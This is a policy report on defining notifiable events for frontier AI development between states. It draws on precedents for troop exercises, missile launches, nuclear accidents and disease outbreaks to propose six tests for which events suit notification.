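# Defining notifiable events for frontier AI development

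## Notification between states, and how frontier AI is developed

States warn one another about certain events on their own territory, such as large troop exercises, missile launches, nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. A warning gives neighbours time to prepare and makes them less likely to mistake an exercise for an attack. A notifiable event is one that a state has agreed to tell other states about, beforehand or when it happens. Governments have only begun to ask which events should be notifiable for frontier AI models, meaning the models at or near the highest level of general capability at their time. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or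 what notices each side would give the other. Both questions were still open on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and public statements did not say who would staff the channel.

A list of notifiable events lets an official who learns of an incident check whether it meets a trigger, the condition that calls for a notice, instead of deciding on the spot whether to tell the other state. Some triggers set a threshold for a measured quantity, such as 9,000 troops or 10^26 computing operations. The obvious candidate triggers in AI are large training runs, the discovery that a model has a dangerous ability, model releases, a company's internal use of its own model, and serious incidents. Judging them requires knowing something about what notices do between states and how companies build these models.

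### Confidence-building measures

Notification is one of what diplomats call confidence-building measures, which states use to make their conduct more predictable to each other without limiting what they may possess. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Puscas for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from the UN disarmament office's definition of these measures as planned procedures to prevent hostilities, avert escalation, reduce military tension and build trust between countries. The term entered diplomatic language in 1975, when 35 states agreed in the Helsinki Final Act to exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and let observers watch, all voluntarily.

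Arms control goes further than confidence-building measures. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, describes it as agreement to forgo researching, developing, producing, fielding or using certain weapons. The line between the two is not entirely clear. Puscas counts limits on how many very large exercises a state may hold in a given period as "constraint" confidence-building measures, but these restrict armies' activities without limiting what they own.

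States agree in advance which events require a notice, whereas a hotline is open to whatever either side chooses to say, and neither has to pick up. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) uses this episode to show how much a hotline depends on both sides being willing to use it. A notice requires less of its recipient, who need not answer. If a state has promised notices and a neighbour sees an event that requires one without having received it, the neighbour also knows that something is wrong.

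In periodic data exchanges, states report on a fixed schedule. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, for instance, fill in yearly forms about their laboratories, biodefence programmes and vaccine plants. Puscas reports that returns have been scant and inconsistent. Unwillingness is the bigger cause, but some states lack trained staff, and others send wrong information because they are short of time or their agencies fail to coordinate. Critics have also warned that the forms could fall behind the science. Notices about AI could have the same problems, and AI science moves faster. Unlike a yearly form, though, a notice can arrive while the recipient still has time to act.

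A licensing authority can refuse to allow an activity, and a ban prohibits it, but a state that only has to notify others does not need their permission. A government could combine licensing with notification by licensing a developer at home and notifying other governments. Puscas points out that a promise to announce an activity is implicitly a promise not to carry it out unannounced, so even a pure notification rule restrains states a little.

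The two basic kinds of notice between states are prior notices of planned events and alerts about unplanned ones. A UN expert group recommended both for outer space in 2013. It wanted states to announce planned spacecraft launches, and manoeuvres that could endanger other objects, and to report emergencies and uncontrolled re-entries that pose a high risk. AI development also has both planned and unplanned events.

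Whether such measures work depends on the parties. CNAS cites the Himalayan border, where agreements between China and India did not prevent the clashes of 2020 but probably limited deaths, because both sides generally followed the agreements' rule against using firearms.

### The life of a frontier model

A defence ministry already knows about the exercises it has to announce because its own forces hold them, but most developers of frontier models are private companies. Notification about AI therefore takes two steps. The developer tells the government in whose jurisdiction it works (its home government), and that government tells other states. What the developer, its home government and other states each know changes as a model moves through its stages.

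**Chips and data centres.** A developer buys or rents tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and houses them in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. The chip supplier, the cloud company, the electric utility and the local planning office learn of this, as does anyone who buys satellite images. Traces that outsiders can observe without the developer's help are called signatures. Outsiders cannot tell from these signatures which model the chips will train, or whether they will train one at all, since the same chips also run finished models for customers.

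**Pre-training.** A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the chips process enormous quantities of text, code and other data, repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months. Most people mean pre-training when they say "training run", although the term covers any computation that produces or substantially improves a model.

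The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that the chip stores in a form of scientific notation. FLOP is a total, and FLOP per second is a speed. The two connect like this:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time in seconds

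A training run on 25,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and working at 40% of peak, performs 10^19 operations per second. It reaches 10^26 FLOP after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. An outsider might estimate the number of chips and their peak speed from purchases and power use. The developer has the percentage of peak speed achieved and the length of the run in its logs, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can see part of this information.

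**Post-training.** The pre-trained model predicts text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, on human ratings, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training can make the model much more capable, and developers can repeat it many times on the same pre-trained model. Only the developer knows when post-training starts and stops, and from outside it may look like any other computing work in the data centre.

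**Evaluation.** Staff, and sometimes invited outsiders, then measure what the model can do and try to provoke harmful behaviour, which is known as red teaming. Shoker and colleagues observe that new capabilities often come to light only in testing after training, so even the developer may not know about them earlier. The results stay with the developer and its testers, plus any government body that takes part. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists several US agencies with some role, including the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the State Department, and finds that none clearly owns model evaluation or release decisions. A June 2026 executive order began to set up a classified evaluation process focused on cyber abilities, but participation is voluntary. China has a similar problem with a different structure.

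Before releasing a model, developers usually have their own staff use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. This internal deployment can last for months, and some models are never released. Hardly anyone outside the company knows about it unless the company or its employees disclose it, or a law requires the company to report it.

**Release.** Most companies release a frontier model through an interface. Customers send requests over the internet while the weights stay on machines that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Other developers publish the weights, which anyone can then download, run and alter, and nobody can recall them. The release date is public in both cases, but with open weights the developer can no longer see what people do with the model. Shoker and colleagues describe the case of GPT-J, an open model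 that someone retrained on posts from the forum 4chan and put on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which first restricted access and then removed it.

Companies keep changing models after release. They add tools, allow more time for reasoning, or run more post-training, sometimes without changing the product name. Users notice some of these changes, but only the developer has a full record of them.

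In practice the stages overlap. Developers test a model while it is still training and return to post-training after release, so when a model is "finished" depends partly on the definition. Outsiders see most when the data centre is built and when the product is released, and least in between, when the developer learns whether the model is dangerous.

### Earlier proposals for AI

Three earlier efforts drew up lists of confidence-building measures for AI, and none of the lists includes notice of a training run. The CNAS report of January 2021 dealt with military uses. Scharre and Horowitz offered their ideas for discussion, without advocating any in particular. These included talks between academics and between armed forces, openness about how militaries test AI systems, marks that show how autonomous a vehicle is, and a commitment to human control over nuclear launches. The idea nearest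 to notification was an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which states could share information about deployments of autonomous systems in disputed areas. Part of its appeal was that other states can watch what a drone does, even though they cannot inspect its code from outside. The report also raised an objection that applies beyond weapons, which is that sharing good testing methods, if it works, makes an adversary's systems more reliable too.

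By 2023 attention had moved to general-purpose models. OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California hosted a workshop for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society, and Shoker and colleagues wrote up the results. The participants listed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards (documents that set out a model's intended uses, limits and test results), labels and watermarks for AI-generated content, joint red teaming, table-top exercises, and dataset and evaluation sharing.

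Incident sharing came closest to notification, but workshop participants could not settle which model behaviours or misuses would count as an "incident". They suggested a possible distinction between a new and dangerous ability, such as designing a biochemical agent, and large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. They also did not resolve why a party would join, or how it could assure others that its reports were accurate while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. System cards are similarly hard for outsiders to check, and rival states have reasons to overstate or understate what a model can do.

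Shoker and colleagues argued that performance research and safety research are separate enough for rivals to share their safety research while keeping their performance research private. That may explain why their list omits training runs. The size of a run is a clue to performance, so notifying a rival of one would reveal some of the information the bargain was meant to protect.

At the end of May 2024, UNIDIR then held a closed workshop with government delegates from all the UN's regional groups. They scored ten suggested measures, split into sixteen options, first for acceptability (political feasibility) and then for impact (how much good the measure would do), on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (high). Puscas reports these averages. Where a measure had two options, their scores appear in order.

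| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| National AI strategies: commit to writing one; share best practice | 3.7; 3.6 | 3.3; 3.2 |
| AI safety: exchanges between national experts; a new international mechanism | 3.1; 2.8 | 3.3; 3.1 |
| Legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons: publish the method; fund training | 3.0; 3.3 | 3.3; 3.4 |
| Military-to-military talks: escalation scenarios; uses other than weapons | 3.4; 3.3 | 3.5; 3.4 |
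| Civilian research on safety and cybersecurity: national support; academic exchanges | 3.3; 3.5 | 2.8; 3.2 |
| Agreed principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Sharing best practice in testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Non-proliferation and misuse: national controls; joint work by experts | 3.3; 3.5 | 3.3; 3.4 |
| A UN group of governmental experts on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

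These numbers are limited evidence. Puscas does not name the states or say how many there were, and calls the results illustrative. The averages fall between 2.5 and 3.7, so a gap of a tenth of a point probably means nothing. The larger gaps are more informative. Delegates found it easiest to accept a national strategy, which a state can write alone and with little political difficulty. They gave the highest impact score to agreed principles for high-risk uses but scored that option lower on acceptability, perhaps, Puscas suggests, because it implied a political commitment. A notification duty would also be a commitment, so one might expect a similar pattern, but nobody asked delegates about one. In the discussion, delegates did mention incident reporting and a mechanism for signalling unexpected system behaviour as possible forms of cooperation, but neither was among the sixteen options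 they scored.

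## How exercises, missile launches, accidents and outbreaks are notified

States have had notification duties for about half a century and have broken some of them. Four arrangements together cover the main ways of writing such a duty, and their terms differ a good deal.

| | Trigger | Threshold | Timing | Content | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document 2011 | A military exercise on land | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 large guns | 42 days before | Purpose, dates, area, command, forces | All other participating states |
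| US–Soviet launch agreement, 1988 | Launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile | None, every launch counts | At least 24 hours before | Date, launch area, impact area | The other party |
| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | An actual or likely release of radioactive material that may cross a border | Possible significance for safety in another state | "Forthwith" | Nature, time and place, then cause, quantities and forecasts | Affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency |
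| International Health Regulations, 2005 | An outbreak or other health event | One case of four named diseases, or two "yes" answers to four questions | Within 24 hours of assessing the event | Laboratory results, cases, deaths, measures taken | World Health Organization |

### Troop exercises

The Vienna Document grew out of the Helsinki notices of 1975, which covered manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops and were due 21 days ahead. Negotiators later lowered the troop threshold and lengthened the notice period in several steps. The 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include the United States, Canada, Russia and the Central Asian states, adopted the current version in 2011. It is politically but not legally binding. The PIR Center (2022), a Russian research institute, calls it one of the few mechanisms for political and military cooperation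 in Europe.

A state must give notice of an exercise that involves, at any time, at least 9,000 troops, 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 guns, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 mm calibre or more. It must also invite observers if the exercise reaches 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, or if at least 3,500 troops land from the sea, by helicopter or by parachute. As the Arms Control Association explains in *The Vienna Document* (2023), the rules mainly concern ground forces, so exercises involving only ships or aircraft do not count, whatever their size.

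Several other provisions support the notices. By 15 November each year, states send each other a calendar of the exercises they plan for the next year. Each state must accept up to three inspections a year. A state worried by another's troop movements can ask for an explanation and then call a meeting.

Commanders sometimes test readiness by ordering troops out without warning, and a notice 42 days ahead would reveal the test. The Document therefore exempts these exercises from the 42-day requirement. If the exercise is above the threshold, the state must still give notice when the troops start, but it need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

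Russia has used this exception for some very large exercises. In March 2015 it held one in the far north during Norway's exercise Joint Viking, which Norway had announced well ahead. Russia first put the number of troops at 38,000 and later at 80,000. Analysts still disagree about whether the Russian exercise broke the Document, and Norway did not complain to the OSCE. According to *Russian Snap Exercises in the High North*, regularly using such exercises to avoid notification goes against the spirit of the agreement. By 2020 Western forces were also holding more exercises at short notice.

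Other disputes have been about how many troops took part. In September 2016 Russia held the Kavkaz 2016 exercise in its south. It declared 12,500 troops, 500 below the level at which it would have had to invite observers. Afterwards the chief of the Russian General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, said that about 120,000 people had taken part. Both figures could be true, because the thresholds apply to the number engaged at any one time, and an exercise that runs in stages with new troops in each can involve far more people than its declared size. NATO governments suspected that Russia had chosen the figure to keep observers away.

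Zapad 2017, an exercise held by Russia and Belarus, caused a longer argument. The two countries declared 12,700 troops, 300 below the level at which they would have had to invite observers. Shortly before the exercise, Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, had said that more than 100,000 would take part, and other Western estimates also exceeded the declared figure by tens of thousands. A later Western view is that the declared figure was close to correct.

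Much of the disagreement is about which troops were part of the exercise. Russian forces were training elsewhere at the same time, and including them gives a much higher total than counting only the declared exercise. The Document counts troops in the same activity under a single operational command. A state could therefore keep its number down by putting related exercises under separate commands, and it is hard for outsiders to tell these from exercises that really are separate. Western governments did not believe the notice, and a notice does little to reassure governments that don't believe it, even if it is accurate.

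The notification rules faced a much harsher test in the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In February 2022 the three Baltic states asked Belarus how many troops and weapons were taking part in a joint exercise with Russia in Belarus. Belarus replied that the exercise was below the threshold, although NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops there. Ukraine asked Russia to explain its build-up near the border. Russia did not answer within the 48-hour deadline and did not attend the meeting that Ukraine then called. Russian troops invaded on 24 February, some of them from Belarus. The notices and questions did not prevent the invasion, but other governments did learn something from Russia's failure to answer.

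The Vienna Document has not been replaced, and states still use parts of it. The Arms Control Association reported in early 2023 that many states had hosted no inspections since 2020, officially because of the pandemic, but that the electronic exchange of military data had continued. Since 2012 the OSCE has also encouraged states to announce large exercises that fall below the thresholds. States can choose to give notice of surprise exercises too. In February 2025 Belarus voluntarily gave notice of a snap readiness exercise, including its aims, timing and number of participants, according to the state news agency BelTA (*Belarus notifies states parties to Vienna Document of Armed Forces combat readiness exercise*, 2025).

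### Missile launches

A test launch can look like the start of a nuclear attack for the first few minutes, and a government that sees one on its radar has very little time to decide which it is. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce some launches to each other but not all. The U.S. Department of State lists the gaps in its introduction to the 1988 launch agreement. A 1971 agreement covered only launches that would leave a country's own territory in the direction of the other. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required warnings to ships and aircraft, but these only marked an area to avoid and did not have to mention a missile. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never took effect, would not have covered submarine launches or single launches that stayed within national territory.

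The 1988 agreement, which has six short articles, removed these distinctions. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, regardless of direction or purpose.

A launch notice gives little more than the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. For a submarine launch, the sender need only name the sea or the quarter of the ocean, so the submarine's position stays secret. The sender also chooses the size of the impact area. A notice is valid for four days, and the sender need not report a postponement or cancellation within that time. The two sides exchange notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which are staffed by translators and experts. Either side can leave the agreement with 12 months' notice.

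*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study for the think tank Pacific Forum, found no reported disruption to the agreement since 1988. The State Department confirmed in 2025 that the agreement remained in force independently of New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired on 5 February 2026. Russia said in 2023 that it was still sending notices. The notices are confidential, so evidence of compliance is limited. The conclusion that both sides were still complying after February 2026 rests largely on neither having accused the other of stopping.

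Russia notified the United States in November 2024 before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin's spokesman said the notice came 30 minutes before the launch. Russia probably did not have to give notice, because the Pentagon classed the Oreshnik as an intermediate-range missile and the 1988 agreement covers only longer-range and submarine-launched missiles. It presumably gave notice so that Washington would not mistake the launch for something else.

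Attempts to expand launch notification have mostly failed. The START I treaty of 1991 added the missile type to the notices and gave access to the data that missiles broadcast in flight, but those provisions lapsed in 2009. In 2000 the two governments signed memoranda for a joint centre in Moscow, where Americans and Russians would share early-warning data, and for notices before and after launches. The notices would also have covered shorter-range missiles and rockets carrying satellites. Neither the centre nor the notification system ever operated. The plans stalled over money, liability and tax, and Russia would not go ahead while the United States was building missile defences with NATO in Europe.

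Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states last, while broad and intrusive ones fail when the parties do not share enough interests. Their account of India and Pakistan complicates this conclusion. A modest agreement the two countries signed in 2005 requires 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, but each has since complained that the other did not give notice of some tests. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, and in March 2022 India accidentally launched one that crashed more than 100 km inside Pakistan. India did not use its hotlines, and acknowledged the launch two days later at a press conference.

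The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 extends launch notices to roughly 150 states and covers both ballistic missiles and space launches. Compliance has been uneven. The United States sent no notices for years, and Russia suspended its own in 2008, partly for that reason. The United States began sending notices in 2010, hoping Russia would resume. Members keep the notices confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many launches go unannounced.

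A notice also has to reach the right people. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian officers mistook it for an American submarine-launched missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody in the Russian government had passed the message on to the radar crews. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to firing anything. The 1988 agreement did not cover the launch, because Norway was not a party and the rocket was not a weapon.

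### Nuclear accidents

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. On 26 September governments adopted the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which took effect a month later, once Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway had joined. It has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

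A state must report a nuclear accident that meets three conditions. The accident must involve a reactor, a fuel or waste facility, or another listed use of radioactive material. It must have released radioactive material or be likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be one that might, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The negotiators did not define that phrase or attach a number to it, so the state where the accident happens has to judge whether a release qualifies.

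A government must also give notice of accidents at private companies, because the convention covers the activities of any person or legal entity under its jurisdiction or control. Under the same arrangement, a home government would be responsible for giving notice of accidents at an AI developer.

The convention requires notification in two steps. The state must first report "forthwith" that an accident has happened, what kind it is, and when and where it occurred. It must then promptly send any other information it has that would help others protect themselves, including the likely cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather forecast and the protective measures it has taken. The state need only provide the data it has at the time, and must update them as the emergency develops, so it cannot use uncertainty to justify delay. Each party must also keep a contact point available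 at all hours.

The state notifies the Agency and, directly or through the Agency, the states that the release may affect. The Agency then informs its members and the other parties.

The convention's list of facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons. States may voluntarily give notice of other accidents, and the five recognised nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would do so for accidents with nuclear weapons. Parties can also opt out of the convention's arbitration rules, so there may be no court to decide whether a state should have given notice.

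In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that comes from spent nuclear fuel. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses fuel at its Mayak complex. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no state sent a notice, so other countries learned of the release only from their own air monitoring. The levels that reached Europe were too low to harm anyone's health, so even a state that admitted the release could have argued that it did not trigger a duty to notify.

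### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations are the rules under which countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. The older version had a fixed list of diseases that countries had to report, which by the early 2000s had shrunk to cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in late 2002. It was not on the list, so China had no duty under the Regulations to report it. Within months, SARS had spread to more than two dozen countries.

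Governments rewrote the rules, and the result, WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), has applied since 2007. It kept a short list and added a way to deal with events that nobody has thought of. Officials use a one-page chart. According to the chart, which WHO drew up, a single case of any of four diseases always requires notice: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. Cholera, Ebola, yellow fever and some others always go through a set of questions, and so does any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause. Officials ask:

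- Does the event have serious effects on people's health?
- Is it unusual, or did it come as a surprise?
- Is there a real danger that it will spread to other countries?
- Are other countries likely to respond by restricting travel or trade?

A country must notify if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* sets the deadline at 24 hours from the assessment, not from the event. Countries are supposed to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but a government that is slow or reluctant to look into rumours can still delay its notice.

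The Regulations partly make up for this by letting WHO act on unofficial reports. It can ask the country concerned to confirm or deny them, and the country should give a first reply within 24 hours. WHO did this at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, after its office in China found a statement about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health authorities' website on 31 December 2019. WHO asked China for information on 1 January, and Chinese officials provided it on 3 January, later than the Regulations call for. WHO could ask only because the Wuhan authorities had already published the statement.

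Countries also have a reason not to report outbreaks. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the variant of the Covid-19 virus that WHO named Omicron, and within days many countries had closed their borders to travellers from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that others were punishing it for its ability to detect variants quickly. The fourth question on the chart is whether the news will lead to restrictions like these, so the events with the strongest case for a notice can also be the ones that most harm the country reporting them.

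In 2024 WHO's members adopted the *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, which introduced the "pandemic emergency" as a higher level of alarm. The United States rejected them in July 2025 (HHS, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations*, 2025). It had already given notice that it would leave WHO, and the one-year notice period ended in January 2026. Most countries still report under the Regulations, but the United States, one of the countries best able to detect outbreaks, is no longer a dependable part of the system.

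### What China does

China's position matters for AI because the leading developers are in China and the United States. China takes part in the accident convention, which it signed on the first day with a reservation, and it reports to WHO. It is outside the Vienna Document, which is limited to OSCE members, and it has not joined the Hague Code. It has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009 but has avoided talks on one with the United States.

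Alberque and colleagues suggest several reasons why China is reluctant to notify the US of its missile tests. A notice could tell US intelligence when and where to point its sensors. It would also draw attention to how often China tests, which in 2021 was more than the rest of the world combined. Beijing also worries that if Washington feels safer, it will take more risks near China's coast. Chinese officials have objected to copying the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, arguing that it implies an adversarial relationship. The two countries did sign a memorandum on notifying major military activities in 2014, but it is not binding and does not oblige either side to announce anything in particular.

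In practice China is somewhat more open than this suggests. It regularly publishes warnings to aircraft and ships about areas that its missile tests will make dangerous. On 25 September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile over the Pacific for the first time since 1980, and told the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand beforehand. French Polynesia complained that nobody had told it. Alberque and colleagues think China probably said more than usual because it feared condemnation from the region, and they hope a formal agreement could follow. However, one notice is limited evidence, and China chose when to give it and which countries to tell.

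### How the thresholds have worked

The Vienna Document relies on troop counts. A state can get around them by reporting a false number, or by dividing an exercise between commands or stages and reporting a true number for each part. The declared numbers for Kavkaz 2016 and Zapad 2017 were both just under the threshold that would have required observers. Two cases do not prove intent, and a planner who wished to comply might also stay below the threshold. But a fixed threshold makes evasion easy, and it makes even an honest declaration of 12,700 troops look suspicious.

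Lowering the threshold would help only a little. More exercises would become notifiable, but states could still keep exercises below the new threshold, and they would have to send and read many more notices about routine training.

The launch agreement covers every launch, so the parties have no numerical threshold to argue over, and it is clear whether a missile has left its silo or submarine. The other side will probably see the launch on radar or by satellite, so a state that kept quiet would gain little and could cause a panic. The agreement has succeeded partly because of this rule, but also because launches are rare and easy to see, the notice reveals almost nothing, and both governments fear starting a nuclear war by mistake. A rule covering every event might work much less well for events that are common or that outsiders cannot see.

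Parties can also disagree about which events such a rule covers. The missile India launched by accident in 2022 was a cruise missile, and the Oreshnik fell outside the 1988 text, although Russia sent a notice anyway. These disagreements are narrower than those about troop numbers, because the parties can settle most of them in advance by writing a better list of missiles.

Numerical thresholds are less useful for accidents and outbreaks, because nobody knows at first how serious the event will become. The accident convention leaves that judgement to the state with the most to be embarrassed about and gives it little guidance. The health rules narrow the judgement by combining a list of events that must always be notified with questions that can catch an event nobody foresaw. Some AI incident rules borrow from these models. The questions still work only if an official is willing to answer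 yes, and it helps if somebody else can ask why no notice has come.

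## What makes an event suitable for notification

A notifiable event is an occurrence for which a state has agreed in advance to send a particular message to particular recipients by a particular deadline. China told five countries about its Pacific missile test in 2024, but the test was not a notifiable event because China had not promised any of them notice. The yearly forms under the Biological Weapons Convention have recipients and a deadline, but they describe a state of affairs rather than a particular occurrence.

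A useful definition also separates the events a government must assess from those it must report. According to WHO's *IHR brief 2*, a country must assess any event that may meet one of the four criteria on the outbreak chart, and must notify WHO of any event that meets two. Without the duty to assess, a government could avoid the duty to notify by not investigating events.

The record of the older agreements suggests six tests for a candidate event:

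1. It has a recognisable start.
2. The state that must give notice learns of it in time.
3. Other states could misread it or need to prepare for it.
4. Other states have some way to check it.
5. Its threshold is hard to game.
6. A notice of it can be useful without giving away much.

A missile launch meets all six criteria. An event can fail one and still be worth notifying. For instance, outbreaks often have no clear start, but countries report them anyway.

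### The six tests

An event suitable for notification has a recognisable start, as a missile launch does. Psychological harm from chatbots has no such start. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applies them to ten cases. One case is OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The paper calls this a standing condition, meaning a harm that continues at a low level across a large population, with no moment when it starts or ends. A trigger that requires only that such a harm exists is met every day, so officials could send notices constantly, until nobody read them, or never send one.

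One proposal is to make the trigger an abnormal change. Banks expect some fraud, compare their losses with a baseline, and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. A sudden rise in harm among chatbot users could similarly count as an event. This needs a reliable baseline, though, and private developers hold most of the data. A slow rise could also go unnoticed if officials kept updating the baseline to match. Karson and Koh's provisional proposal in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is simpler. It defines an AI incident as a "discrete event" that needs an urgent large-scale response, and leaves out slow problems such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. That makes the channel easier to run but excludes some real harms.

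Prior notification is possible only for events that the notifying party knows about in advance. A government can easily give 24 hours' notice of a missile test because it plans the test, but it cannot give prior notice of an accidental launch. The 1971 US–Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war therefore contains a separate duty to report unexplained missile incidents immediately.

For AI, the company usually knows about an event before the government does. Gomez and colleagues note that developers are often the only ones who can see a hazard before it does harm, and that they have the least incentive to report it. Those who later see the harm may not be able to trace it to the model. Karson and Koh accept that poor domestic visibility could cause confusion between the two governments, but they would still set up the channel now because it will take time to build. Planned events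 are easier to report in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify their government before a frontier training run, which is long and expensive and requires extensive planning.

Notification suits events that a foreign government might misread or need to prepare for. The research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995 was roughly the size of the Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile. Norwegian scientists had launched 607 research rockets since 1962, all much smaller, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018). Anatoly Sokolov, a general in Russia's missile warning service, said afterwards that civilian and nuclear missiles look practically the same early in flight. Retraining a customer-service chatbot fails this test, because no foreign government would misread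 it or need to do anything about it.

An event is better suited to notification if others can check that it happened. Radar and satellites can detect a launch, but work in a biology plant is much harder to identify from outside. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example, from research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. If a state announced that a plant had started a batch of vaccine, a suspicious neighbour could not easily confirm it.

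Daley puts large AI clusters between missile silos and fermenters, because they are easy to see but a single site may serve customers, researchers and the military. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, add that having AI does not show how a state intends to use it, and that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

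A notifiable event should have a threshold that is hard to game. A rule that covers every launch, like the one in the 1988 agreement, has no limit for a state to stay under, but its wording can still leave gaps. The pact between India and Pakistan excludes missiles fired from submerged submarines. It also lets a state launch several missiles within one notified window, which Alberque and colleagues warn can deepen fears of a surprise attack combined with a test.

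Troop numbers are a poor trigger for notification because commanders can divide an exercise into smaller ones. Counts of computing operations have a similar weakness. Daley notes that developers could split a training run between companies or countries, and that better algorithms could produce the same capability with less computation.

A trigger without a number can be just as easy to avoid. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes that governments notify legislatures about certain offensive uses of autonomous systems. The trigger is a finding by the government itself, and the paper acknowledges that a government that never makes the finding never has to notify anyone. For one category of operations, the proposal ties notification to authorisation instead. In AI development, too, a trigger tied to something a developer must do, such as starting a training run or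 releasing a model, would be harder to avoid than one tied to a conclusion that the model is dangerous.

A notice of the event should be useful without disclosing much. A missile launch notice gives the date, launch area and impact area, but doesn't reveal how well the missile works. A submarine leaving on patrol would be unsuitable because a useful notice would have to say where it was going, and the patrol depends on keeping that secret.

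Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this conflict between transparency and security is a main reason arms control fails. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their argument to AI and is fairly optimistic, suggesting that states could reveal less by separating the clusters that train the most advanced models from the computers that run military AI.

Whether an event is suitable also depends on what the notice would reveal. Shoker and colleagues argue that test results can show what a model does with less risk of revealing how its developer built it. Plans for a training run are more sensitive. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, lists a run's expected dates and expected FLOP among the things companies could disclose beforehand. He warns that competitors could use either to estimate the model's performance and cost, and could use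 the dates to guess when it will be released. He is writing mainly about disclosure to the public and to companies' home governments, and giving the same details to a rival state would be a bigger step.

### Reassurance and warning

Other states may misread an event or may need to prepare for it, and these two problems call for different notices.

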